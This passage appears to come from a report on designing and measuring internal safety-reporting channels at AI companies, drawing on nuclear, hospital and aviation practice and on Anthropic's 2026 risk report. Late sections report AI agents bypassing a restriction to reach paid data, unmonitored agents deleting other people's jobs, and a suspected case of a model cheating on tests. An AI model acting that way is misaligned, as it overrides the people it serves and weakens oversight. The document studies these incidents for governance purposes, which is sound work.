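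The NRC has since focused on speed. Under its new process, staff rate each issue's significance as low, medium or high. They record and close low-rated issues without further action, review medium ones, and send high ones to other procedures. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the target time for a differing professional opinion has fallen from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Reviewers now work on a case full-time instead of fitting it around their ordinary jobs, which should save a lot of time without making the review less careful.

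The agency tried its new approach on two non-concurrence cases, which took an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 previously. Two cases are enough to show that a faster review is possible, but not that the answers are as good.

The 2025 report also included a plan to eliminate appeals. Of the 63 opinions, 25 went to appeal, and only one appeal changed the outcome. The NRC concluded that appeals weren't worth the resources.

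That figure is hard to interpret because few appeals would succeed either if the first decisions were nearly all right or if senior managers simply backed the people below them. Appeals may also improve first decisions, because managers have a motive to be careful when they know someone senior might read their reasoning. The value of the one success depends on what it changed, and a correction to a reactor's safety requirements could easily justify 24 unsuccessful appeals.

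Without an appeal, the head of the office that took the disputed position could have the last word on it, unless the new process also changes who decides. An AI company should therefore keep appeals, though it can make them much shorter.

*Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) draws on a workshop and interviews with former NRC officials. The officials wanted the agency to hear disagreements without spending disproportionate resources on them, and suggested matching the effort to the safety significance and finding ways to settle cases early. This is sensible, but 20 of the 26 former positions it lists were on the commission or in management, so the advice comes mostly from the side that worries about how much time disagreements take.

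### The power to stop work

Even a fast review doesn't protect anyone while it is going on. Toyota's assembly lines are the best-known example of letting ordinary workers stop the work. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that worker's station. If the leader hasn't solved the problem by then, that section of the line stops until someone does.

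The worker's pull starts a countdown, and the line stops unless somebody finds a good reason to let it continue. The worker doesn't have to persuade anyone first, whereas the people who disagreed at OpenAI and the NRC had to convince a manager before anything changed.

A temporary stop is worthwhile if it is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose 300 people use the example company's coding assistant, and each loses 20 minutes of work when it is off for an hour, or 100 hours in total. If only one stop in six involves a real fault, as with the cases that the stricter triage threshold flags, the company loses 600 hours of work for each real fault. That is a lot of work to lose for one hour of protection, especially if the filter has already been off for eleven days.

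A countdown before the stop greatly reduces the hours lost. Suppose the assistant goes offline only if nobody can confirm within ten minutes that its filter works. If someone confirms this in time for all five false alarms, only the real fault causes an outage, and the hours lost fall from 600 to 100. The company can then let anyone start the countdown.

In general, anyone should be able to order a stop that is short, easy to reverse and harmless in itself. Switching off a public service may not be harmless, because a hospital or a person in distress might be relying on it.

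| Stop | Who may order it | When it takes effect | Who may end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause an internal tool | Anyone, including contractors | After ten minutes without a satisfactory check | Specialist or on-call engineer |
| Postpone a launch by one working day | Specialist or deputy | At once | Executive responsible for safety |
| Limit or withdraw a public service | On-call engineer | At once | Head of engineering, after hearing from the specialist |

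Reporting a user to the police doesn't belong in this table because it can't be undone. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's temporary measure was to ban the user, which was quick and reversible but protected the product more than the public. After banning a user, a company still has to decide separately whether that person is dangerous.

### Can a minority block decisions?

Managers may worry that one determined employee could hold up every launch with repeated appeals. The risk is real if an appeal automatically stops the work and has no deadline. A company can avoid this by setting deadlines for appeals and letting work continue by default while they are decided.

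The NRC's rules limit obstruction in several ways. An employee who files an opinion must carry out the tasks that follow from the final decision, even if they disagree with it. Employees can appeal only once, and the appeal can't introduce new issues. The agency won't reconsider a settled issue unless someone brings significant new information.

For the example company, a reasonable rule is to allow one appeal per decision, filed within ten working days and answered within five. Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal. The decision stands during the appeal unless carrying it out can't be undone, as with publishing a model's weights. In that case, the company pauses the action, and the person hearing the appeal must decide within one working day whether to continue the pause. The employee can ask for a delay but can't impose one.

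Suppose staff appeal ten of the 200 decisions a year, and each appeal takes an executive half a day. If one appeal in 25 succeeds, as at the NRC, the company would change one decision for about every 12 days of executive time, or one every two and a half years. That time is well spent if the decision concerns a model that could help someone make a weapon, but not if it concerns a trivial setting. The executive can therefore answer minor appeals in a few lines and spend the time on serious ones.

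Some disagreements, like the one over the contractor's chemistry results, need more time than a deadline allows. In those cases the executive can make an interim decision and set a date to look at the evidence again.

### What a useful answer contains

Most people who use the channel will never appeal, and the answer they get may determine whether they use it again. Harrison warns that a bad experience can discourage the submitter from raising another view, and that colleagues who hear about it may also stay silent.

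Silence after a report can also discourage hospital staff from reporting. Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia about reporting mistakes and accidents. Lack of feedback was the barrier they agreed with most often (58 per cent of doctors and 62 per cent of nurses). This supports answering every case, but the survey didn't test whether people reported more once they got feedback, so a company can't use it to estimate how many more cases to expect.

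If the reply is only "We have looked into this and taken appropriate action", the engineer can't tell whether the filter was off, or even whether the company checked the right system. A monthly status update, such as California requires for some disclosures, could be just as uninformative.

To give a useful answer, the company should tell the person who raised the question what it found, what it decided and why, and how to appeal. It should explain how it checked, because that person may know that the check would miss the problem. When giving its reasons, it should mention any serious alternative that the decision owner rejected. If part of the answer is secret, the company should say so and name someone with access who has reviewed that part. It should also say what nobody knows yet.

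Even when nothing was wrong, the answer should explain what the raiser saw. An engineer who learns that a logging fault caused a blank column can recognise the same fault next time, and won't feel foolish for asking.

### An answer to the engineer

Suppose the specialist finds that the filter on the coding assistant really was off. The specialist could send this reply on the same day.

> You asked whether the coding assistant's safety filter should be off, because the log shows no blocked requests for eleven days. It should have been on. An update eleven days ago disconnected the filter, and nobody had approved an exemption. I read the settings myself and then sent a test request that the filter should refuse, and the assistant answered it. The on-call engineer limited the assistant to five people at 10.05 this morning. The team reconnected the filter at 11.20, and it refused the same test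 request five minutes later. Everyone now has access again. I decided to keep both the filter and the assistant on. Our policy requires a filter on every internal assistant, and I saw no reason for an exception. I considered keeping the assistant offline until we had reviewed the past eleven days, but that wouldn't make new requests any safer now that the filter works. We don't yet know whether the assistant gave anyone a dangerous answer during those eleven days. We are running the filter over the old requests, and two people with the right access will read anything it flags. I'll send you the result by Friday. The person who files incident reports with the state also has this case. I'll reopen it if we find a dangerous answer, or if the filter blocks nothing for three days in a row. If you disagree with my decision, you can tell me or write to the executive responsible for safety within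 ten working days. You don't need new evidence, and you'll have a reply within five working days. You may also speak to a lawyer or an outside authority at any time. Thank you for asking about this. Several people had probably seen the same log. I'd like to credit you in the summary that other staff can read, but I'll leave your name out unless you agree.

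## Testing whether the channel is used

The engineer got an answer within hours, but the case record doesn't include the people who saw the same log and told nobody. A manager reading the record could easily conclude that the channel works well.

The number of cases in a channel is roughly the number of matters people should have raised, multiplied by the share they did raise (the capture rate). The example company's 200 cases a year could be 80 per cent of 250 matters or 20 per cent of 1,000. If the count falls to 150 next year, the company may have safer systems or more frightened staff. To find out which, someone has to look for the matters that nobody raised.

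### Do companies with more reports do better?

The main evidence against treating a rise in reports as bad news, as some managers do, is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which AIWI cites. The study covers nearly two million reports from NAVEX, the firm that has run Anthropic's anonymous line. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the researchers considered a company's use of its system more active when more employees reported, their reports contained more detail, and managers followed up more often.

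A NAVEX Global article (2018) on the researchers' findings reports that, over three years, an increase of one standard deviation in active use was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer lawsuits and 20.4 per cent lower settlements. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six others do.

The active companies were also older and more profitable, so they may have had better managers or better lawyers. Researchers can adjust for profit and age, but they can hardly adjust for how honest a company's executives are. Being in court often could also cause low reporting, rather than result from it, if employees become afraid to put anything in writing. Because the measure combines the number of reports with what managers did about them, it can't show that extra reports help a company that ignores them. The study is a good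 reason not to panic when reports increase, but it doesn't establish how many reports a company should have.

### Hotline benchmarks

Companies often compare their own figures with those from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and report-management software. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 4,052 organisations, which have about 77 million employees and received 2.37 million reports in 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest figure yet, and substantiated 44 per cent of its reports. The median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28. Online reports were more likely to be anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, says 56 per cent of its cases are anonymous.

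At NAVEX's median rate, a company of 1,000 people would receive 16 or 17 reports a year. The example company's 200 is far more, but most of those are questions, while 92 per cent of the reports in NAVEX's data are allegations and nearly half concern workplace conduct, such as incivility or harassment. The company should compare only its allegations with NAVEX's rate.

Even then, the comparison depends on what each organisation counts. Those that logged only hotline and web reports had a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees. Those that also logged emails, walk-ins and conversations with managers had a median of 2.36, so a company could more than double its rate by recording reports it already receives.

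The benchmark also leaves out the organisations with the fewest reports, because NAVEX includes only those with at least ten in the year. A company of 1,000 people therefore can't appear in the data with a rate below 1 per 100. This is probably part of the reason that organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees have a median of 3.27, while the medians for larger size groups are all close to 1, so a small company with a rate below 3.27 may be quite ordinary.

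NAVEX has a commercial interest in treating record volumes as a sign of trust, and its customers have all chosen to pay for a reporting system. The figures may still be accurate, but they count only the reports that people made. The middle 80 per cent of organisations range from 0.3 to 13.6 reports per 100 employees, too wide a range to show whether any one of them has a problem.

### What hospital staff leave out

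Hospitals can look for unreported harm in patient records, which exist whether or not anyone files an incident report. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, studied 795 records from three large US hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Trained reviewers searched each record for clues, such as an order to stop a drug or a dose of an antidote, and a doctor then judged whether medical care had harmed the patient. This method found 354 harmful events, compared with 35 found by an automated search of the codes hospitals assign when patients leave and four found by the hospitals' own reporting systems, which rely on staff to speak up.

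Staff reported four of the 393 known events, or 1 per cent. The three counts add up to the total, which suggests that the record reviewers had missed those four. If so, searching the records can't replace staff reports, even when it finds nearly a hundred times as many problems.

Classen and colleagues counted any physical injury that care had contributed to and that needed further treatment or monitoring, even if no one could have prevented it. That includes known side effects of drugs, which many nurses wouldn't think to report, so the 1 per cent figure doesn't mean that staff concealed the other 99 per cent.

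HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) tested this more directly, using a national random sample of 780 older or disabled patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme. Doctors read the patients' records and identified 302 harmful events. HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general, then described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether its reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and staff had reported 40 of them, or 14 per cent. Of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, staff had reported two.

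Hospital administrators thought staff probably hadn't seen 62 per cent of all the events as reportable. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually did report. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews kept a list of events that staff had to report. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, and falls are obvious, familiar and often covered in training. These findings support giving staff a written list of triggers, although nurses often fail to call a rapid-response team even when a patient meets a listed criterion.

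The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients from October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events (35 per cent), had missed 49 per cent, and gave unclear answers about the rest. The 35 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier 14 per cent, because HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* also counted events that hospitals found through other surveillance. Record reviews flagged 54 per cent of the captured events and real-time monitoring flagged 40 per cent. Hospitals may have become much better at searching their records while their staff reported no more than before.

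An AI company can copy the method. Its logs may show what a model did in more detail than any patient's chart, but they rarely show what an employee noticed. A search could find the missing filter, but it would almost certainly miss the contractor's suspicion about the chemistry tests if the contractor had told nobody.

### Soltes's test of company hotlines

Some reports never arrive because the hotline doesn't work. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, drew a random sample of 250 large listed US companies, then rang their phone lines and followed their web links. He found at least one obstacle to reporting at 49 (21 per cent) of the 231 companies he could test.

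The most common problem, with 20 cases, was a link to the hotline provider's general page, which only told callers to ask their employer for the right address. Thirteen websites were incomplete or didn't work, emails to four addresses bounced, and two phone lines were dead. One company's email address for anonymous reports accepted messages only from identifiable company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report.

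Some of the faulty links may have been in old public documents while staff had newer ones. Even so, companies with stronger financial controls were more likely to have a broken channel. Soltes suggests that companies set up working hotlines and then fail to maintain them. If so, passing a test at launch is weak evidence that the channel still works two years later.

He also sent companies 638 messages based on four invented dilemmas. Companies closed or ignored 64 of them within two weeks and answered the other 90 per cent, usually in about five days. That is better than critics of hotlines would expect, but the answers varied widely. One message asked whether to let a city council member use the company's car park for a child's school, given that the council might later rule on the company's zoning. The 46 companies that gave a direct answer split about evenly between yes and no. Some of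 that split may be legitimate, because company policies differ. Two other companies sent a question about delaying invoices, a possible accounting fraud, to human resources. A company that tests its own channel should therefore check what the answers say as well as how many it gets.

### Can people find it?

The example company could begin with 30 people chosen at random, including contractors and new staff. A tester describes a situation to each person in ordinary words, such as an internal tool that seems to be running without its safety filter, and asks them to show where they would raise it. The tester times them and notes where they look first. The tester shouldn't mention the channel's name, because a worried person may not know it. One Anthropic employee, for example, had to guess keywords to find a reporting link.

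If 24 of the 30 people find the channel within two minutes, that is 80 per cent, but with so few people the true figure for all staff could plausibly be from 62 to 91 per cent. The test can expose a channel that hardly anyone can find, but it is too small to detect a modest improvement from one year to the next. The list of places where people looked first is probably more useful than the percentage, because the company can put a link in each of them that week.

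### Marked test cases

Next, the company submits invented cases through every route into the channel, including the anonymous line and the emergency contact. One executive who doesn't run the channel keeps a list of these cases and can call off a test at once. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when.

Soltes had to write messages that wouldn't cause damage, partly because his university's lawyers worried about misrepresentation. He asked about things that hadn't happened yet and used words such as "suppose", which made it unlikely that a company would start an expensive investigation. A company testing its own channel can do the same, and its test cases should never accuse a real person or give anyone a reason to switch off a working system. To test the route for allegations, the tester could ask who would see a complaint about a manager.

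Test cases also take up the specialist's time. If the specialist fully investigated 12 a year, arrivals would rise from 4 a week to 4.24, and the average time for every case would rise from one week to about 1.3. The executive should therefore reveal that a case is a test once the specialist has sorted it, sent it to the right person and written a first answer.

Twelve successes would be encouraging but far from conclusive, because a channel that loses one report in five would pass all 12 tests about 7 per cent of the time. The testers also have nothing to fear, so their tests can't show whether a frightened employee would use the channel.

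### Asking about the concerns people kept

Only the people who stayed silent can explain why, and a survey is the simplest way to reach them. It should ask what they saw and did rather than how comfortable they feel speaking up, since people who say they are comfortable have often held something back. Three questions are enough. In the past year, did you see anything involving AI that you thought might be unsafe or against policy? Did you raise it, and with whom? If not, why not? The last question can list the four reasons for silence as answers (not knowing where to raise a concern, doubting that it mattered, expecting no result and fearing the consequences), so that the company knows which remedy to try.

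Suppose 600 of the 1,000 staff reply to the survey, 90 of them had a concern, and 36 of those told nobody. The company should report that 40 per cent of those with a concern told nobody. Reporting the 36 as 6 per cent of all respondents would sound reassuring only because most respondents had nothing to raise. The 400 who didn't reply may include the most frightened staff. An outside firm should collect the answers, and it shouldn't publish results for any group so small that a manager could guess who wrote what.

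A survey also misses problems that people didn't recognise. In the inspector general's 2012 study, failure to recognise a problem probably explained about seven in ten of the unreported events.

### Working out the capture rate

Somebody outside the channel has to search incident reviews, fault reports and system logs for matters that met a written trigger. The reviewer should finish the list before checking which items became cases, because starting from the case record would fill the list with matters that people had raised and make the reporting rate look far too high. The search should stay out of private messages, and managers must not use it to punish people who kept quiet, or staff will put less in writing.

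Suppose the reviewer finds 40 matters that should have been raised, and that staff had raised 14 of them:

**capture rate = matters raised / matters that should have been raised = 14 / 40 = 35 per cent**

With only 40 matters, chance could easily have moved this figure. A simple way to get a 95 per cent interval is to add two to each group first, giving 16 raised out of 44, or 36.4 per cent. The standard error is √(0.364 × 0.636 / 44), about 7.3 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors either side gives an interval of about 22 to 51 per cent.

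The company can be fairly sure that staff failed to raise a large share of these matters, but not of much more. If staff raise 20 out of 40 the next year, the rate will have risen from 35 to 50 per cent, but chance alone could quite easily produce a rise that big. Halving the width of the interval would take about 160 matters, which a company of this size may not have.

The rate also gives a rough estimate of how many matters staff didn't raise. If the channel received 35 matters that met a trigger that year, and they were 35 per cent of the total, there were about 100 such matters and staff left 65 unraised. The interval gives a total of about 70 to 160. This assumes that the search was no more likely to find raised matters than unraised ones. But a dramatic failure tends to produce both a report and an incident review, while a quiet one may produce neither, so the true total is probably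 higher.

The reviewer should also read the 26 unraised matters one by one. If 24 were brief logging faults and two involved models getting around their monitoring, the company should worry mostly about those two.

### When a measure becomes a target

Each of these figures stops being useful once someone's bonus depends on it. NAVEX Global describes compliance officers whose executives stated a goal of zero reports. A company can meet that goal by not telling employees that the system exists. A target for more reports is less dangerous, but managers can meet it by asking their teams to file trivial questions.

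Speed targets encourage people to close cases early. Suppose nine cases take five days each and the contractor's chemistry case takes 60, for an average of 10.5 days. If the specialist closes the contractor's case on day five with the note "passed to the testing team", the average drops to five days even though nobody has established whether the model is cheating. The company can discourage this by counting a case as closed only when the person who raised it has an answer with reasons, and by publishing the age of the oldest open case next to the average.

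A target for substantiated reports would discourage people from raising "worried" cases before they had proof. Even the capture rate can be manipulated. If the reviewer drops 20 of the 26 unraised matters on the grounds that nobody could have been expected to recognise them, the rate rises from 35 to 70 per cent without any extra reports. This distortion needn't be deliberate; the inspector general found in 2025 that hospitals often missed harm because they defined it narrowly. The people who run the channel therefore shouldn't decide what belongs on the list, and nobody's pay should depend on the result.

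| Measure | How it can mislead | What to check beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | It falls when systems get safer and also when staff give up | Capture rate, and the survey of concerns people kept |
| Share of anonymous reports | A high share may mean distrust, or an anonymous line that people trust | How many people gave fear as their reason for silence |
| Share substantiated | A high share may mean that people wait for proof | Number of "worried" cases |
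| Days to close | It falls when staff close cases early | Reopened cases, and the age of the oldest open case |
| Share of staff who find the channel | People may find it and still not use it | The survey |
| Test cases answered | A prompt answer may be wrong, and testers have nothing to fear | A second specialist's reading of the answers |
| Capture rate | It rises if reviewers narrow the list, and it omits matters that left no trace | Length of the list, and a second reviewer's version of it |

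## Using the cases in governance

The engineer got a clear answer and the filter works again, but an update had disconnected it, and another update could do the same to a different tool. If nobody compares the cases, the company could answer three people well without noticing that they had all found the same fault. US aviation has pooled reports from the whole industry for 50 years. It started after a crash that might have been prevented if news of an earlier near miss had spread.

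### Why NASA runs aviation's reporting system

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

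The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, agreed to pay for such a system and asked NASA to run it. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it recognised that these powers would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA, which has no such powers, opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

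The FAA may still learn of a pilot's mistake from another source, such as a controller. Its advisory circular on the programme gives the pilot limited protection in that case. The FAA can record the violation, but it won't normally impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence. NASA keeps no record of who filed a report, but it date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name and sends it back so the pilot can prove they filed.

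A company can copy both parts of this arrangement. The specialist who handles cases shouldn't write anyone's performance review. Someone who disconnects a filter by mistake and reports it promptly should face no penalty for the mistake, but this protection shouldn't extend to someone who switches the filter off to meet a deadline and then confesses. Without such a limit, managers would probably refuse to honour the protection the first time a serious offender invoked it.

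### What happens to a report

NASA receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. Anyone may file one, but pilots sent about seven in ten of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026. An analyst with experience in the relevant branch of aviation screens each report and removes anything that could identify the sender. Analysts also code reports using a fixed set of categories, so researchers can find every report of a particular kind of event in NASA's *ASRS Database Online*.

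If a report suggests a hazard that needs fixing, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to fix it. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Of the 36 it sent in February 2026, 13 concerned an airport's facilities or procedures. NASA also publishes *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter of anonymous accounts that gets about 1.5 million reads a year.

NASA says ASRS reports contributed to several changes in how crews fly, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The case for ASRS therefore rests on the hazards it helped identify and the rules it helped change, which is weaker evidence than lives saved but stronger than the number of reports filed.

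NASA does not verify the reports it receives through ASRS and can't order an airport to change a confusing sign. It sends an alert, and the organisation that receives it decides whether to act. A company doesn't need to copy this limitation, because its chief executive can require a named person to respond.

### Collecting without investigating

Health care borrowed incident reporting from aviation, with disappointing results. Carl Macrae, who studies how organisations learn from failure, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had concentrated on collecting many reports and had done too little to investigate them. In his view, a report should prompt an inquiry into how the work is done, and the people running it need the time and authority to get something changed.

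An AI company could easily make the same mistake, because a dashboard of cases by month and department is much easier to produce than an explanation of why filters keep failing. The example company has an advantage over a national health system, since one person can read all of its 200 cases a year. The company should put most of its effort into investigating a few of them thoroughly.

### Why voluntary reports can't give rates or trends

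To calculate how often filters fail, a company needs to know how many failed and how many were running. Voluntary reports provide neither figure. The company would also need the capture rate (the share of failures that get reported), which can change from month to month.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which collects voluntary reports from 292 participating members, faced this problem in 2025. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, a drop of 30 per cent. The foundation suggested that the season, safer flying or better training might explain the drop, but so might lower participation. AIN (2025), a trade publication, suggested that lower participation could be the more likely explanation because reporting to other systems had stayed high.

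In a later review, ACSF was more confident. It argued that near-miss reports had not risen in proportion to traffic because airspace tools were coping better, and it ruled out a fall in reporting as the cause. That may be right, but the number of reports can't establish it. Changes in the number of ASRS reports are also hard to interpret. ASRS received about 11,000 reports a month in early 2025 and 20 per cent fewer in February 2026. February is a short month, which explains some of the drop, but the reports themselves can't explain the rest.

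Reports are much better at proving that something can happen than at showing how often it does. A single report that an update disconnected a tool's filter is enough to justify checking every other tool. The company can then calculate the rate from the number of tools it checked and the number that had no filter.

### A common record

To compare cases, the company needs the same facts about each one. The engineer's form had five fields, and the specialist adds the rest as the case proceeds.

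| Field | Who fills it in | Entry for the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| System | Specialist | Internal coding assistant |
| What the raiser saw | Raiser | No blocked requests for eleven days |
| Trigger | Specialist | Silent safeguard |
| Finding | Specialist, after checking | The filter was off |
| Cause | Specialist, with the system's owners | An update disconnected it, and nobody tested it afterwards |
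| Times | Specialist | When the fault began, when someone raised it, when the danger stopped and when the raiser got an answer |
| Change | Decision owner | Filter reconnected; no wider change yet |

The raiser's observation needs its own field because different faults can look alike. The next person with a blank log will search for "no blocked requests", but the cause may be a logging fault rather than a missing filter. The cause field matters most for finding patterns. If the specialist wrote only "filter problem", readers couldn't tell whether an update had disconnected the filter or a manager had switched it off.

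Codes are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. Suppose the specialist and the deputy separately read 40 old cases and mark those where a safeguard was missing. Each marks eight, and they agree on 34 of the 40 cases, or 85 per cent. That figure overstates their consistency, because most of the agreement is on cases that obviously had nothing to do with safeguards. Of the 11 cases that at least one of them marked, they agreed on only five.

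The Cohen's kappa statistic corrects for agreement by chance. Two people who each marked 20 per cent of cases at random would agree on 68 per cent of them (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8).

**kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.53, the two reviewers should discuss the six cases they disagreed on, rewrite the definition and test it on new cases. Otherwise a pattern could appear or disappear just because someone else is filling in for the specialist.

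### Deciding what counts as a pattern

Once a month, the specialist, the deputy and an engineer from outside the channel should read the new cases alongside any cases from the past year that have the same code. An hour or two should be enough for about 17 new cases.

Three cases may share a code by chance. If 50 cases a quarter fell at random across 25 codes, each code would get two on average, but about eight would get three or more. Reviewers therefore have to check whether the cases have the same cause. Two filters that failed after updates deserve more attention than five unrelated questions about passwords.

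For each pattern, the reviewers choose one person with the authority to remove the cause. That person has ten working days to reply in writing with a change, a plan to find out more, or a reason for doing nothing. If they don't reply, the pattern goes to the executive responsible for safety. A committee is a poor choice because each member can assume another will write the reply.

### Removing names and keeping the lesson

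NASA's analysts remove identifying details but keep the facts that make a report useful. This is harder at a company of 1,000 people, where "a contractor on the chemistry tests" might describe only two people and colleagues would know which one. The company could write "someone testing a new model" and give the quarter instead of the date. It should show the text to the raiser before other staff see it, because the raiser knows best which detail would identify them.

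Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) takes a similar approach to cases involving outsiders. Anthropic sorted the cases into four categories, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee. It didn't name the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail than usual for the same reason. Other developers can still look for the same four kinds of behaviour in their own models, but they have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the real-world effects were minimal.

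The company should store names separately from the case record and delete them once the period for appeals and retaliation checks has ended, unless the law requires it to keep them. After the names are deleted, though, nobody can ask the raiser a follow-up question.

### Anthropic's eleven months without filters

In August 2026, a real case of missing filters led Anthropic to revise its published risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) is the most detailed press account of the case.

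From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped a would-be attacker.

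A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there was no blank column for anyone to notice. The example company's trigger for silent safeguards would have missed this fault. To catch it, a company needs to list every place where its models run and send each one a test request that the filter should refuse.

Neither The Next Web nor Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary by a blogger who writes about AI, explains how Anthropic found the gap. An employee may have raised it, or an engineer may have come across it during other work. The case therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic's reporting channel worked or failed.

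Anthropic had a Claude model search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

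That conclusion is probably right, but the check was least thorough where an attacker could most easily have hidden. Anthropic acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor. If the 30 transcripts were drawn from the 378 flagged ones, there could still be about 35 bad transcripts among the 378 even if none turned up in the sample.

The discovery also led Anthropic to revise an earlier judgement. Its February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk and had rated the risk as very low, but the company now says it was low. The August report also raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", but because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's more useful conclusion for governance is that the gap implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

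Other cases in the same report support this. Mowshowitz describes filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of training data. A configuration error stopped them from working for several generations of models, and nobody noticed. In another case, an employee set agents to work on a sensitive computer cluster. Anthropic didn't monitor that employee's AI use, and old instructions left the agents unmonitored too. Staff found out only because an agent deleted other people's jobs. A reviewer could give all three cases the same code, "safeguard off and no alarm", even though they look like unrelated mistakes in different parts of the company. Someone could then be responsible for finding more cases like them.

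### An outside tip and a review by Claude

Anthropic had another problem on the same platforms. In April 2026, someone outside the company told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and were using the models for things outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which was running without blocking filters for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access route the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

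The ninety-minute response was fast, but the route had been open for several weeks. A board that saw only the response time would think the company had done very well, so the record should also show when the fault began. The case is also a good reason to let outsiders use the channel.

Before publishing the report, Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything. In a 24-minute review, the model described the draft as candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", partly because a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident entirely instead of publishing an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not expand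 the draft in response.

The review is part of the misalignment chapter it covers in the report, so it is not an independent check on the account of the missing filters. A Claude model assessing Claude models also has a conflict of interest, which the review acknowledged. Even so, this is a good use of AI in governance, because comparing a draft with thousands of internal messages would take a person weeks, and people can check each criticism against the records. A review that found no problems would be much weaker evidence, because the model could have missed or hidden something.

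Outside reviewers have since examined parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. That arrangement is better because without such a right, readers can't tell whether a short review has been censored.

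### What reaches Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. It describes what the company must send to its board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who choose some of the directors.

| Information | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that the company may have broken the policy | Update every quarter, whether or not the company substantiated them | Not specified |
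| A substantiated report with a material safety risk | Prompt notice | Not specified |
| Each approved risk report, with internal feedback on the draft | Yes | Yes |
| Plans and developments related to risk reports | Not specified | Regular briefings |

Sending unsubstantiated reports to the board is a good rule, because managers might otherwise dismiss an awkward report without telling the board. Sending the internal feedback is better still, since it shows directors what the company's own experts thought was wrong with a report, as well as the version the chief executive approved.

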